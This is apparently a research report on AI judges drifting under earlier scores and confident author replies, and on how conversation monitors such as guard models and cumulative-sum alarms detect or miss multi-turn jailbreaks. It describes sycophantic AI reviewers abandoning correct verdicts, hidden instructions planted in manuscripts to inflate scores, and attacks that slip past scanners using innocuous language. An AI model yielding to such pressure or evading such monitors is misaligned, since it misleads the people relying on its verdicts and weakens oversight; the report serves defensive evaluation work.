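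The Infobip team prepared 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer to each, with instructions to be competent but not exceptional, and that text never changed. Eight judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. They did so under three conditions:

1. **No metadata.** The judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria.
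2. **Revision notice.** The prompt added that the answer was a revision.
3. **Old score.** The prompt added that the answer was a revision, which attempt it was (first to fourth) and what score it had received before.

The old score was a random number below 3.99. It was therefore always a fail and had nothing to do with the quality of the answer, but the team did not tell the judges so. Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings, which makes

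$$8 \times 20 \times 3 \times 4 \times 100 = 192{,}000$$

calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
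| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Every average fell, and the drop was statistically significant for all the judges except Llama 3.1 8B. The two rises in acceptance could be due to chance. Claude's drop varied widely between tasks, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25. All eight models predate 2026, so newer judges may react differently.

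Some answers already scored close to 5 without metadata, so their scores had little room to rise. That does not explain the whole effect. Among the 60 judge-task pairings whose average started between 3 and 4.5, 50 fell, and the mean change was −0.23.

The drop also varied by task, averaging about 0.3 for creative writing, factual questions and summaries but only 0.05 for code review. The code review figure is weak evidence that judges are steadier on technical material, because the category had just five texts and the judges were apparently scoring written code reviews rather than code itself.

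### Whether the number itself does the work

The overall effect splits into two steps:

$$\mu_{\text{score}} - \mu_{\text{none}} = (\mu_{\text{revision}} - \mu_{\text{none}}) + (\mu_{\text{score}} - \mu_{\text{revision}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean score under one condition. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the old score. The notice therefore accounts for 0.20 of the drop and the second step for 0.44.

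That second step does not isolate the effect of the old score, because the third prompt also gave the attempt number and laid out the metadata differently. A judge told that it is scoring a fourth attempt might give a lower score whatever the old score was. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that a fair comparison would need the same layout with an irrelevant number. The old scores were also low, so scores would fall whether the extra text made judges stricter or the judges drifted towards the old number. Old scores above the judge's usual one would separate the two explanations, but the team did not use any.

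On the creative-writing task, the size of the old score hardly mattered, and a 3.9 lowered the new score as much as a 1.0 did. The team describes this pattern as threshold-like and found a partial version of it in one of three Llama models. On a summarising task with the same GPT-4.1, however, each extra point on the old score raised the new one by 0.27. If that relationship is a straight line, an old score of 1 lowered the new score by about 0.8 points, while a 3.9 lowered it by almost nothing. The size of the old score therefore matters sometimes, but two tasks are too few to tell how often.

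Data from Infobip's own business gives better evidence. The company checks messaging campaigns against its rules and sorts them into three classes, from compliant to prohibited. The team took 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly and presented one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, as each message's earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages was 76.3% without the wrong label and 68.5% with it.

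With the metadata, GPT-4.1's verdicts that matched the attached wrong label rose by 7.3 percentage points, while those that gave the other wrong label rose by about 0.5. Nearly all the new errors therefore repeated the old verdict, as we would expect if the metadata steered the model. If it had only made GPT-4.1 less accurate in general, the new errors should have been spread about evenly over the two wrong labels.

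### Passing old scores to the next round

Suppose the buyer's reviewer gives section 3 a 2, and the supplier adds the missing auditor's report. The new version deserves a 4.3, and the pass mark is 4. If the old score lowers the new one by 0.41 points, the average drop for GPT-4.1, the section gets 3.89, and the reviewer, now too strict, fails it again even though it meets the standards. The pipeline then stores the 3.89 and shows it to the reviewer in the third round, where it may lower the score again.

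Showing a reviewer the earlier verdict also makes it less likely to correct a mistake. The team gave GPT-4.1 another 222 messages that the older classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it saw no metadata, 51 when the prompt called the task a revision, and only 25 when it could see the earlier label. A pipeline that adds a second reviewer to catch the first one's errors loses about half of that benefit if the second reviewer sees the first verdict.

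The supplier's case depends on the opposite situation, in which an old pass makes a later pass easier. The scoring experiment did not test this, because accepted answers do not return for review in the workflow it imitated. In a six-section review, earlier acceptances stay in view, but they belong to other sections, whereas the old score in the experiment was supposedly for an earlier version of the same answer. A high score for staff training might raise the score for backups, but that is a guess, and Temkit found that past approvals influenced judges less than past rejections did.

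A judge may be right to take an earlier score into account. If a competent reviewer gave the work a 2, it may have a flaw that is easy to miss, and Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which earlier scores helped human raters whose own ratings were noisy. This argument is stronger for a second opinion on the same text than for a review of a revision, because the revision's old score describes an earlier version. A pipeline could pass on the earlier objection ("no auditor's report on backups") without the number, so that the reviewer could check whether the new version addresses it, though this study did not test that arrangement.

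A warning to ignore the metadata eliminated the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. On the summarising task, the warning stopped the size of the old score from mattering, but the overall drop remained (0.46 points, against 0.43 without the warning). Requiring the model to analyse the answer criterion by criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. Operators who cannot leave old scores out of the prompt will have to test any such instruction on their own model and material.

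### Where an AI referee meets the author's reply

Scientific conferences often let authors answer their referees before the final decision. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated the full process, using DeepSeek-R1 for every role on the reviewing side. Three referees read a paper and scored it from 1 to 10. A simulated author replied to each review, the referees reconsidered, and an area chair (the person who weighs the reviews at a real conference) wrote a summary and added a score. Papers with an average score of at least 6 passed. The team used the reviews to revise the others and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds.

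On 100 papers with known outcomes, the average simulated score predicted the real decision 73.7% of the time and had a correlation of 0.50 with the human scores. Revised papers scored significantly higher than their first versions. People also found improvements in the revised papers, so at least some of the increase was justified. But the text changed between rounds, and the referees started each new round from the manuscript alone, so these results do not show whether earlier scores or arguments influenced later scores. Every paper also went through the reply stage, so comparing rounds cannot show what the reply contributed.

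In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of author replies separately. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference: 25 from each of the three levels of acceptance and 25 that were rejected. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 acted as referees and scored each paper from 0 to 10. A program then answered the referee's criticisms with a confident reply that contained no new evidence, and the referee scored the paper again.

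Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points for Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 for GPT 5.1, and none fell. The paper gives the share of scores that rose as 81% in the main text and 89% in a figure caption, without explaining the difference. Scores for rejected papers rose about as much as scores for the best papers.

The study does not describe a comparison with a neutral reply. A referee might also raise its score after a message that only thanked it and asked for a final number, because the request may suggest that a change is due. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, a neutral request to reconsider changed no verdicts, which makes this explanation less likely, but the judges there chose between two answers and could not raise a score by half a point. The result is best read as the combined effect of a second scoring and a confident reply.

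The effect of a half-point rise depends on how the scores are used. A conference that accepts a fixed number of papers would see little change if every author sent such a reply and every score rose equally. If only some authors bluffed, they would gain an advantage over those who replied honestly or not at all. An equal rise in all scores would matter more to a buyer with a fixed pass mark, because more sections would pass.

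Wang and colleagues call persuasion in the reply phase a "foreseeable threat" to future systems. People still handle most of this phase by hand, which limits how far anyone could automate such an attack.

### The 14.66% figure

Wang and colleagues cite a 14.66% rate of changes from correct to incorrect answers as evidence that models give in during such exchanges. The figure comes from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and medical questions. None of the tasks involved reviewing a document, and the models date from 2024.

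The researchers challenged the models' first answers at four levels of strength. The weakest challenge was a plain contradiction. The stronger ones added, in turn, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. In 58.19% of the 15,345 usable replies, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It went from right to wrong in 14.66% of all replies, a figure that is easy to mistake for the share of right answers that the models abandoned.

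That second share must be higher. If 58.19% of replies changed and 14.66% became wrong, the remaining 43.53% became right. At least 43.53% of the replies therefore followed a wrong first answer, and at most 56.47% followed a right one. The models must have given up at least

$$\frac{14.66}{56.47} \approx 26\%$$

of the right answers that the researchers challenged. For a reviewer whose first verdicts are mostly correct, this is the more relevant rate, and the headline number understates it by almost half or more.

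The 58.19% figure has the opposite fault. *FIGS* (2026), a later paper on measuring sycophancy, criticises the study for counting justified corrections and cases of giving in to pressure under one label. Three-quarters of the changes were corrections. The other 25% were corrupting flips, in the terms used for reviewers. That share is far below the 56–63% under Meta's scripted challenges, presumably because so many of the first answers were wrong.

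Fanous and colleagues found that plain contradictions produced the most corrections, while challenges with a citation produced the most changes from right to wrong. This is relevant to author replies because authors and suppliers frequently cite documents, often with good reason. A reviewer that cannot open a cited document cannot tell a real auditor's report from an invented one, and should treat the citation as a claim still to check.

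### How human referees respond to replies

Human referees change their scores too. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that 29.7% of reviews had a different overall score after the author's reply, with most changes at half a point. The AI referees in the test by Wang and colleagues raised at least 81% of their scores. The two rates are not directly comparable, because real replies vary in quality and human referees can ignore them. Still, the models changed their scores much more often, even though the replies they received contained no evidence.

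The factors associated with a score change also seem to differ. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), the best predictors of a changed score were the referee's first score and the other referees' scores. Scores rose more often after replies that backed their clarifications with evidence than after vague or generic defences. This is a correlation, and papers with good evidence to offer may be better papers. Operators could still use the comparison to test their AI reviewer by sending it two versions of the same reply, one with a relevant document and one without. A sound reviewer should respond far more to the version with the document.

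*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a collection of 70,668 reviews and 53,818 author replies from 24 conferences, which is plenty for larger tests. *Position* (2025) outlines one possible experiment, in which a model reads a paper, the first review, its score and the author's reply, and then predicts the referee's final score. An operator should be careful with such a test, because if about 70% of human scores stay the same, a model that always copied the first score would be right about 70% of the time without reading the reply.

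Some datasets keep only the final score, so a researcher may unknowingly pair the text of the first review with a score that changed after the author's reply. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, this mistake made models look better at predicting scores and changed which model ranked first. To measure drift, a researcher needs both the initial and final scores and the time of each.

### Instructions planted in the manuscript

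Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers and found that resistance to hidden instructions depends heavily on the model family. Recent GPT models mostly resisted them, while Gemini models usually raised their scores. A hidden instruction acts on the first reading, without an earlier verdict or a conversation, so a reviewer's resistance to it is a poor predictor of how the reviewer will treat an author's reply. GPT 5.1, from one of the more resistant families, raised its scores more than Gemini 2.5 did when the author merely sounded confident.

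### Direct evidence from whole documents

Some AI referees divide a paper into parts. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MARG that gives different pieces of a paper to different agents. The system introduced in *Beyond Imitation* reads the manuscript in several passes and has separate agents for the main text and the appendix. Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 published papers to test how thoroughly such systems read. The systems found fewer of the contradictions that were further from a paper's main claims.

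That test measures whether a referee notices a fault, not whether it becomes more tolerant of faults after letting one pass. Dividing the work between agents may reduce that risk, since an agent that never read the first verdict cannot rely on it, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

None of these studies has a single reviewer judge a document section by section while its earlier verdicts remain visible, as in the supplier's situation. They also don't test whether the author's description of a code change affects the reviewer's verdict. Developers usually submit a description with their code, and an AI reviewer that reads "minor cleanup, same approach as last week's change" might check the code less closely. A direct test would keep the code identical and vary only the description.

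Planted faults would suit both experiments, because the researcher knows the right verdict in advance. In the test suggested for gradual and sudden change, where every reviewer gets the same final section, the researcher could plant a fault in section 6, after the reviewer has accepted a weak section 2. Deleting the acceptance from some copies of the conversation, but keeping the weak text, would show whether the acceptance itself makes the reviewer more likely to miss or excuse the fault.

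## Why a scanner that reads one message at a time misses the shift

Many operators already run a filter that checks messages to and from a language model for harmful content. A single-message scanner scores how likely each message is to break a rule and flags it if the score is above a threshold. It keeps no information from earlier messages, although the buyer might hope that it would also detect a slip in the reviewer's standards.

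### What current scanners accept

The French company Mistral released one such scanner, Shieldstral, in August 2026. As Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains, each request has three parts: an instruction about context and strictness, a single yes/no question, and the content to judge. The content can be a prompt, a reply, a prompt together with its reply, or an image. The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the score is

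$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The score is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal, and the technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), uses 0.5 as the threshold. Nothing carries over from one call to the next. An operator could check a whole conversation by pasting it into the content field, but Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, warns that very long documents can make the scanner less reliable.

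Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* labels a single string of text as benign or malicious. It reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The scanner then cannot relate the start of a long section to its end, let alone section 6 to section 2.

*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models in general as judging each message in isolation, but some can also read earlier turns. The template for Llama Guard 4 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has room for them, though it asks for a verdict on "ONLY THE LAST" message. Its default categories, which range from violent crime to false information about elections, don't cover accepting weak evidence, though operators can write their own. The older Llama Guard 3 originally scored individual messages, and *TRACE* (2026)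 had to adapt it to take the course of a conversation into account.

Albrethsen and colleagues write the usual method as a function $f(u_t, r_{t-1})$ of the latest user message and the reply before it. This assumes that those two texts contain everything the scanner needs. For the supplier's third section, the two texts contain a summary of a backup trial and the reviewer's approval of staff training, but not the requirement that both should have met.

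### The highest score, the average and the running sum

Suppose a scanner with a threshold of 0.50 scores each of the supplier's six messages. The scores below are invented and probably too high, since a polite paragraph about backups contains little that a scanner for harmful content is built to detect.

| Section | Score | Highest so far | Average so far | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
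| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

None of the six messages scores near the 0.50 threshold, so the scanner lets them all through. Judging the conversation by its highest score (0.30) or its average (0.22) would not change the result.

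The last column comes from a method that engineers have used since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in a production process. It adds up the scores after subtracting an allowance $k$ from each, and it never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the score of message $t$, and $k$ is 0.10. If the buyer sets the alarm at 0.60, it goes off at section 6, although that section's own score is only 0.30.

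*SafeDream* (2026) applies the same sum to attacks on chatbots, after converting each score to log-odds. It cites a proof that no other method detects a change with less delay at the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the pattern of scores before and after the change is known. Neither assumption holds when a supplier adapts each message to the last reply.

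### The price of a more sensitive alarm

An honest supplier can set off this alarm too, just by writing a long document. If every section scores 0.15, each one adds 0.05, so the sum reaches exactly 0.60 at section 12 and crosses it at section 13. In *SafeDream*, reaching the line is enough, so the alarm would come at section 12.

The problem is that the allowance is lower than the honest average. The textbook version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) subtracts the normal average plus a margin, often half a standard deviation. If the buyer raises $k$ to 0.15, the steady honest document stays at zero, but the supplier's total reaches only 0.40. With $k$ at 0.20, it reaches only 0.15. The buyer could lower the alarm to 0.35 to catch the supplier again, but then ordinary variation in honest scores would set it off more often.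 The two documents' averages, 0.15 and 0.22, are so close that few settings would flag the supplier's document without also flagging the honest one.

Long exchanges also cause trouble for the plain scanner. If it wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ messages is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the scanner wrongly flags 1% of messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6% over six messages and 39% over fifty. To keep that chance at 1% over fifty messages, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000, and a threshold strict enough for that would let more real problems through. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely. If one phrase keeps triggering the scanner, the false alarms will be concentrated in fewer exchanges, and the share affected will be lower than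 39%.

One solution is to set the alarm threshold for the whole conversation instead of for each message. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) chooses the most sensitive threshold that still keeps the chance of any false alarm over an entire conversation below a fixed limit. But the main version of its monitor averages the last 20 available readings, and the paper counts an alarm as a success if it comes within 33 turns of the change. A six-section review would end before that monitor produced its first value.

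Length can also mislead more elaborate detectors. Mishra and colleagues point out that longer sessions tend to look riskier in benchmarks, and that a fixed weighted sum of warning signs cannot correct for this. A detector that learned this association would rate long documents as riskier whether or not their authors were honest.

### A published argument against averaging

Guida and colleagues cite Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) as showing that averaging the risk of each turn into one number is "insufficient by construction". Corll was looking for a way to combine the scores of simple pattern-matching filters without running another language model.

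Corll's proof is short. If every message gets the score $s$ and message $i$ has the weight $w_i$, the weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_i s\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = s$$

however many messages there are. When the scores differ, the average still cannot exceed the highest of them, so it can never cross a threshold that every single message stayed below. In Corll's example, every message scores 0.5 against a threshold of 0.7, and the conversation passes at any length. Corll also tried the average on nine handwritten attacks. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern. Giving later messages up to twice the weight of the first, as Corll did, would raise the supplier's average only from 0.22 to 0.23.

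The proof is correct, but it only rules out using the same threshold for the average as for a single message. With a threshold of its own, the average can work. A limit of 0.20 would catch the supplier (0.22) and pass the honest document (0.15). The cumulative sum does something similar. As long as it has not been held at zero, it equals the number of messages times the gap between their average and $k$. An alarm at $h$ therefore goes off when

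$$\bar{x} > k + \frac{h}{n}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average after $n$ messages. With the buyer's original settings, the limit on the average is 0.20 after six sections and about 0.146 after thirteen, which is why the supplier triggers the alarm at section 6 and the honest document at section 13. The sum is in effect an average with a limit that falls as the exchange gets longer.

Corll also wrongly claims that a conversation scoring 0.5 on every turn gets the same average as an otherwise clean conversation with one suspicious turn. The first has a weighted average of 0.5, but if only the last of four messages scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, the weighted average is 0.17.

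A more serious weakness of averaging is that harmless sections dilute the suspicious ones. Suppose the supplier had opened with twenty harmless sections that scored 0.05 each. The average over all 26 sections would be 0.09, lower than for the honest document. The cumulative sum would stay at zero through those twenty sections, then climb to 0.70 as before.

Averages can still be useful when the problem is visible in each exchange. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an AI judge scored chatbots' replies in mental health conversations one exchange at a time, and the average closely tracked separate scores for whole conversations. But the paper also notes that scoring each exchange alone cannot show how earlier context changes its meaning, and the supplier's references to section 2 depend on that context.

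### How the alternatives performed

Corll's replacement starts from the highest score, adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a pattern, and gives bonuses for signs such as a mix of patterns. Four messages at 0.5 then score 0.95, above the threshold of 0.7. Like the old formula, this one has a ceiling, though a higher one. The share of matching messages cannot exceed 100%, so twenty such messages also score 0.95.

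The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Corll built nearly all the attack conversations from sentences in the same categories as the filter's patterns, so real attacks would probably be harder to catch. The result also depended heavily on the weight given to persistence. When Corll raised it from 0.375 to 0.400, the share of attacks caught rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. Patterns in two of the categories score 0.3, and adding 0.4 brings them exactly to the threshold of 0.7.

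The average and the new formula both caught nothing on two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language. Corll treats these as outside the method's scope because pattern matching cannot follow where a conversation is heading. They are the paper's most relevant result for posture drift, because no way of adding up scores can help if the scores are all zero.

Guida and colleagues compared scanners with systems that use the conversation history. The table shows how often three kinds of multi-turn attack got a harmful answer out of a chatbot, with 50 conversations of each kind.

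| Defence | Gradual escalation | Request split into harmless parts | Written by human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 36% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 22% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 20% | 26% |
| Running risk score, older turns fade | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Whole conversation scored again each turn | 6% | 24% | 50% |

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian are guard models that check messages and replies one at a time. They blocked between 86% and 100% of the escalating attacks, probably because such attacks eventually reach a message or reply that looks harmful by itself. The attacks they let through produced nothing harmful. The guard models did much worse when the request was split into harmless parts. With Llama Guard, 36% of these attacks succeeded, which is more than with no defence. That difference must be chance, since blocking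 messages cannot make a chatbot's answers more harmful.

Neither system that used the history did better than Granite Guardian on the two harder sets. These results do not test Corll's argument directly, because neither system takes a plain average. Guida and colleagues rebuilt both systems from published descriptions and set their constants by hand, so the originals might do better. Still, reading the whole conversation is evidently not enough if the detector scores it badly.

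Their own system runs four separate checks on each message and blocks it if any one of them signals danger. It lowered the rates on the two harder sets to 2% and 14%, though the team had developed the system's instructions partly on the same conversations. They measured false alarms only on single prompts, so it is unknown how often the system would wrongly block messages in a long, honest review. Longer conversations give it more chances to do so, because any check can block any turn.

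### When every message is innocent

Suppose the supplier sends the same six messages to two reviewers. The first accepts all six sections, and the second rejects sections 2 to 6 because they contain no auditor's report. The supplier's references to earlier acceptances would be false in the second exchange, but a scanner that reads only the supplier's messages gives both exchanges the same six scores. Any formula applied to those scores, such as the highest score, the average or the cumulative sum, also gives the same result for both, so no formula or threshold can show that only the first reviewer drifted.

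Drift lies in how a new message relates to the standards and the reviewer's earlier replies. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly, in statistical terms, that the change worth detecting in a conversation may be in how each message depends on earlier ones. The same sentence accepting a supplier's own word is normal under standards that allow self-assessment and a failure under standards that require an audit.

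If the scanner also read the reviewer's replies, it would tell the two exchanges apart, since one set of replies accepts and the other rejects. But it could not show which reviewer was right without the standards, because a mistaken acceptance reads much like a sound one. The buyer could give Shieldstral each section with the reviewer's reply and ask whether the reply accepts a claim without an outside auditor's report. The scanner would still have no memory, but it could in principle flag section 2 at once. Mistral tested the model on questions about harmful content and refusals, so nobody knows how well it would judge audit evidence.

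The supplier's case suits such a check unusually well because its standards require a specific document. If they required only "adequate testing", the reviewer could accept a slightly weaker test in each section, and each acceptance might look reasonable by itself. Only someone who compared section 6 with section 1 would see the shift. A detector with memory can make that comparison, but it will find nothing wrong if it searches the six sections only for harmful content.

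## Trained detectors that remember the conversation

A cumulative sum applies the same fixed formula to every message score, whereas a trained detector learns from labelled conversations how much an earlier message should affect the reading of a later one. It could learn, for example, that a polite reference to section 2 matters more after a weak acceptance than after a rejection. But the detectors built so far learned from ordinary chats and from jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful content.

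### DeepContext and its running memory

Albrethsen and colleagues, at the security company Highflame, built DeepContext to keep a memory of fixed size, so the work per turn doesn't grow with the conversation. It processes each turn in four steps:

1. **Encoding.** BERT, a small language model that converts text into vectors, turns the latest message into a vector $e_t$ of 1,024 numbers. The team trained it to give more weight to words that matter for safety policies.
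2. **Memory update.** A gated recurrent unit, a small neural network, combines $e_t$ with the memory $h_{t-1}$ from the turn before.
3. **Scoring.** A classifier reads the new memory together with $e_t$ and produces a probability of harm. Because it also gets $e_t$ directly, a blatant request can raise the score even if the memory contains nothing suspicious.
4. **Alarm.** The system blocks the message if the probability is above a threshold.

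The memory update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new memory, $z_t$ sets how much of it to adopt, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. The network computes $z_t$ afresh at each turn from the message and the old memory.

Suppose the memory were a single number, now at 0.30, and twenty harmless messages followed, each with a proposed value of 0. If $z_t$ were fixed at 0.25, the memory would fade to about 0.001. If the network had learned to set $z_t$ to 0.02 for such messages, about 0.20 would remain. A trained memory can thus avoid the dilution that twenty harmless sections cause in an average. The real memory has 2,048 numbers in each of three layers, and they are hard to interpret.

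The paper doesn't state the alarm threshold. In its published examples, the system blocked a user message that scored 0.541 and let through user messages that all scored below 0.15. The threshold could be anywhere between those two values. It is also unclear how much the chatbot's replies contribute, because the equations encode only the user's messages but the examples show scores for replies too.

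The team trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. Some of that data is proprietary. The test set had 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. Some test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, but the team kept the individual conversations separate.

DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. The paper gives no false alarm rate, but these figures imply one:

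$$0.83 \times \frac{210}{800} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.86} - 1\right) \approx 3.5\%$$

The same calculation gives approximate rates for the other detectors.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms (calculated) | Average turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 3.4% | 5.73 |
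| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% | 6.09 |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 1.8% | 3.12 |

DeepContext caught far more jailbreaks than Granite Guardian or GPT-5 nano did, at a similar false alarm rate. But if one conversation in a hundred were a jailbreak, about four in five of DeepContext's alarms would be false.

None of the other detectors keeps a memory between turns, but the last four in the table could read the five most recent turns. When the team gave them the whole conversation instead, their F1 scores (which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) stayed the same or fell. Llama Guard's fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The team attributes the drops to harmless text diluting the signs of an attack.

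Memory can't be the only reason for DeepContext's lead. On JailbreakBench, a set of single requests with no earlier turns to remember, it had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for the next best detector. Its encoder and training data must explain that lead, and they may also explain part of its lead on conversations. Testing DeepContext without its memory would show how much they contribute there, but the paper does not report such a test.

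The average delay of 4.24 turns would be long for a six-section review, because by then the supplier's reviewer would have accepted sections 2, 3 and 4 on weak evidence. Qwen3Guard was faster, but it caught so few jailbreaks that its average delay probably reflects the most obvious ones.

### Attention within messages and across them

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks back at earlier messages directly instead of compressing them into a running memory. It uses attention, which lets one piece of text affect how the model represents another. The model gives each piece a new vector, which is an average of other pieces' vectors, using weights it computes from the text.

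The detector applies attention at two levels. The first relates each word (strictly, each token) only to other words in the same message, and produces a vector for every word and a summary vector for the message. The second relates the summaries to one another, so the summary of message 9 can include information from message 3. It can also relate them to individual words in any message, which helps when the warning sign is a single phrase. In the supplier's exchange, only the second level could connect "as you accepted for training" in section 3 with the verdict on section 2.

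Splitting the work also saves computation. With 24 messages of 256 tokens each, attention over the whole text would compare about 38 million pairs of tokens in each layer ($6{,}144^2$), while attention within messages compares about 1.6 million ($24 \times 256^2$).

The team at the security company Zscaler trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, including 5,856 jailbreaks. They also tested simpler versions to show what each kind of attention contributes.

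| Version | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Summaries draw only on one another | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Summaries draw only on individual words | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

All four versions use the same kind of encoder and the same training data, so the 16.5-point gap between the first and last rows is good evidence that relating messages to one another helps. It is better evidence than the DeepContext comparison, where the training also differed. Even the plain-average version came close to Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks with 5.8% false alarms, probably because the team had trained that version on similar attacks. Such training may therefore explain part of the detector's lead over Opus.

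Although Hu and colleagues designed the detector for long conversations, they do not report its accuracy by length. The test conversations ran from 2 to 102 messages and averaged 9.3. They included 278 long, harmless conversations meant to reveal whether the detector was biased against long conversations, but the paper gives no separate false alarm rate for these.

The detector gave message 14 about 2.7 times as much attention in jailbreaks as in harmless conversations, which the team interprets as a sign that it recognises gradual escalation. But if the jailbreaks in that sample were longer, and the averages included conversations that ended before message 14, part of the difference would reflect length.

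In document review, the detector would miss the end of many sections because it reads only the first 256 tokens of each message, which is less than 200 words. It also keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve sections with their verdicts.

### Reading the reply before the author sees it

A detector has to read the reviewer's replies, because the supplier's messages alone cannot reveal posture drift, and when it does so matters. Hu and colleagues' detector drops the latest reply before it decides, so it could react to the acceptance of section 2 only after section 3 had arrived. *THRD* (2026), a defence that needs no training, has a similar delay because one component judges each reply after the chatbot has sent it and uses the result at the next turn. The paper's reasoning is that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack. In a review, however, one concession gives the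 supplier something to cite.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, check the reply before it goes out. Their detector, TurnGate, reads the history, the new message and the chatbot's draft reply, then either passes the draft or replaces it with a refusal. The aim is to block at the turn

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

where $x_t$ is everything TurnGate reads at turn $t$, and $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 once that material would let a capable person carry out the harmful goal $g$. Two conversations with the same user messages can have different values of $t^*$, because one chatbot may give general advice and the other a working method.

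For the supplier's reviewer, the corresponding turn is turn 2, the first acceptance without an audit. If the operator held back that draft verdict, it would never enter the conversation history, so the supplier could not refer to it in section 3 and the reviewer would not reread it before later verdicts.

Shen and colleagues built their dataset from 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, plus 400 harmless ones that use similar technical terms. An automated questioner pursued each goal in 20 conversations, which produced 8,000 conversations with harmful goals and 8,000 with harmless ones. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the correct decision for each turn. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for blocking at the right turn and penalizing it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

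| Detector | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Same base model, labels for whole conversations only | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reads user messages only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
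| GPT-5.2, reads replies too | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

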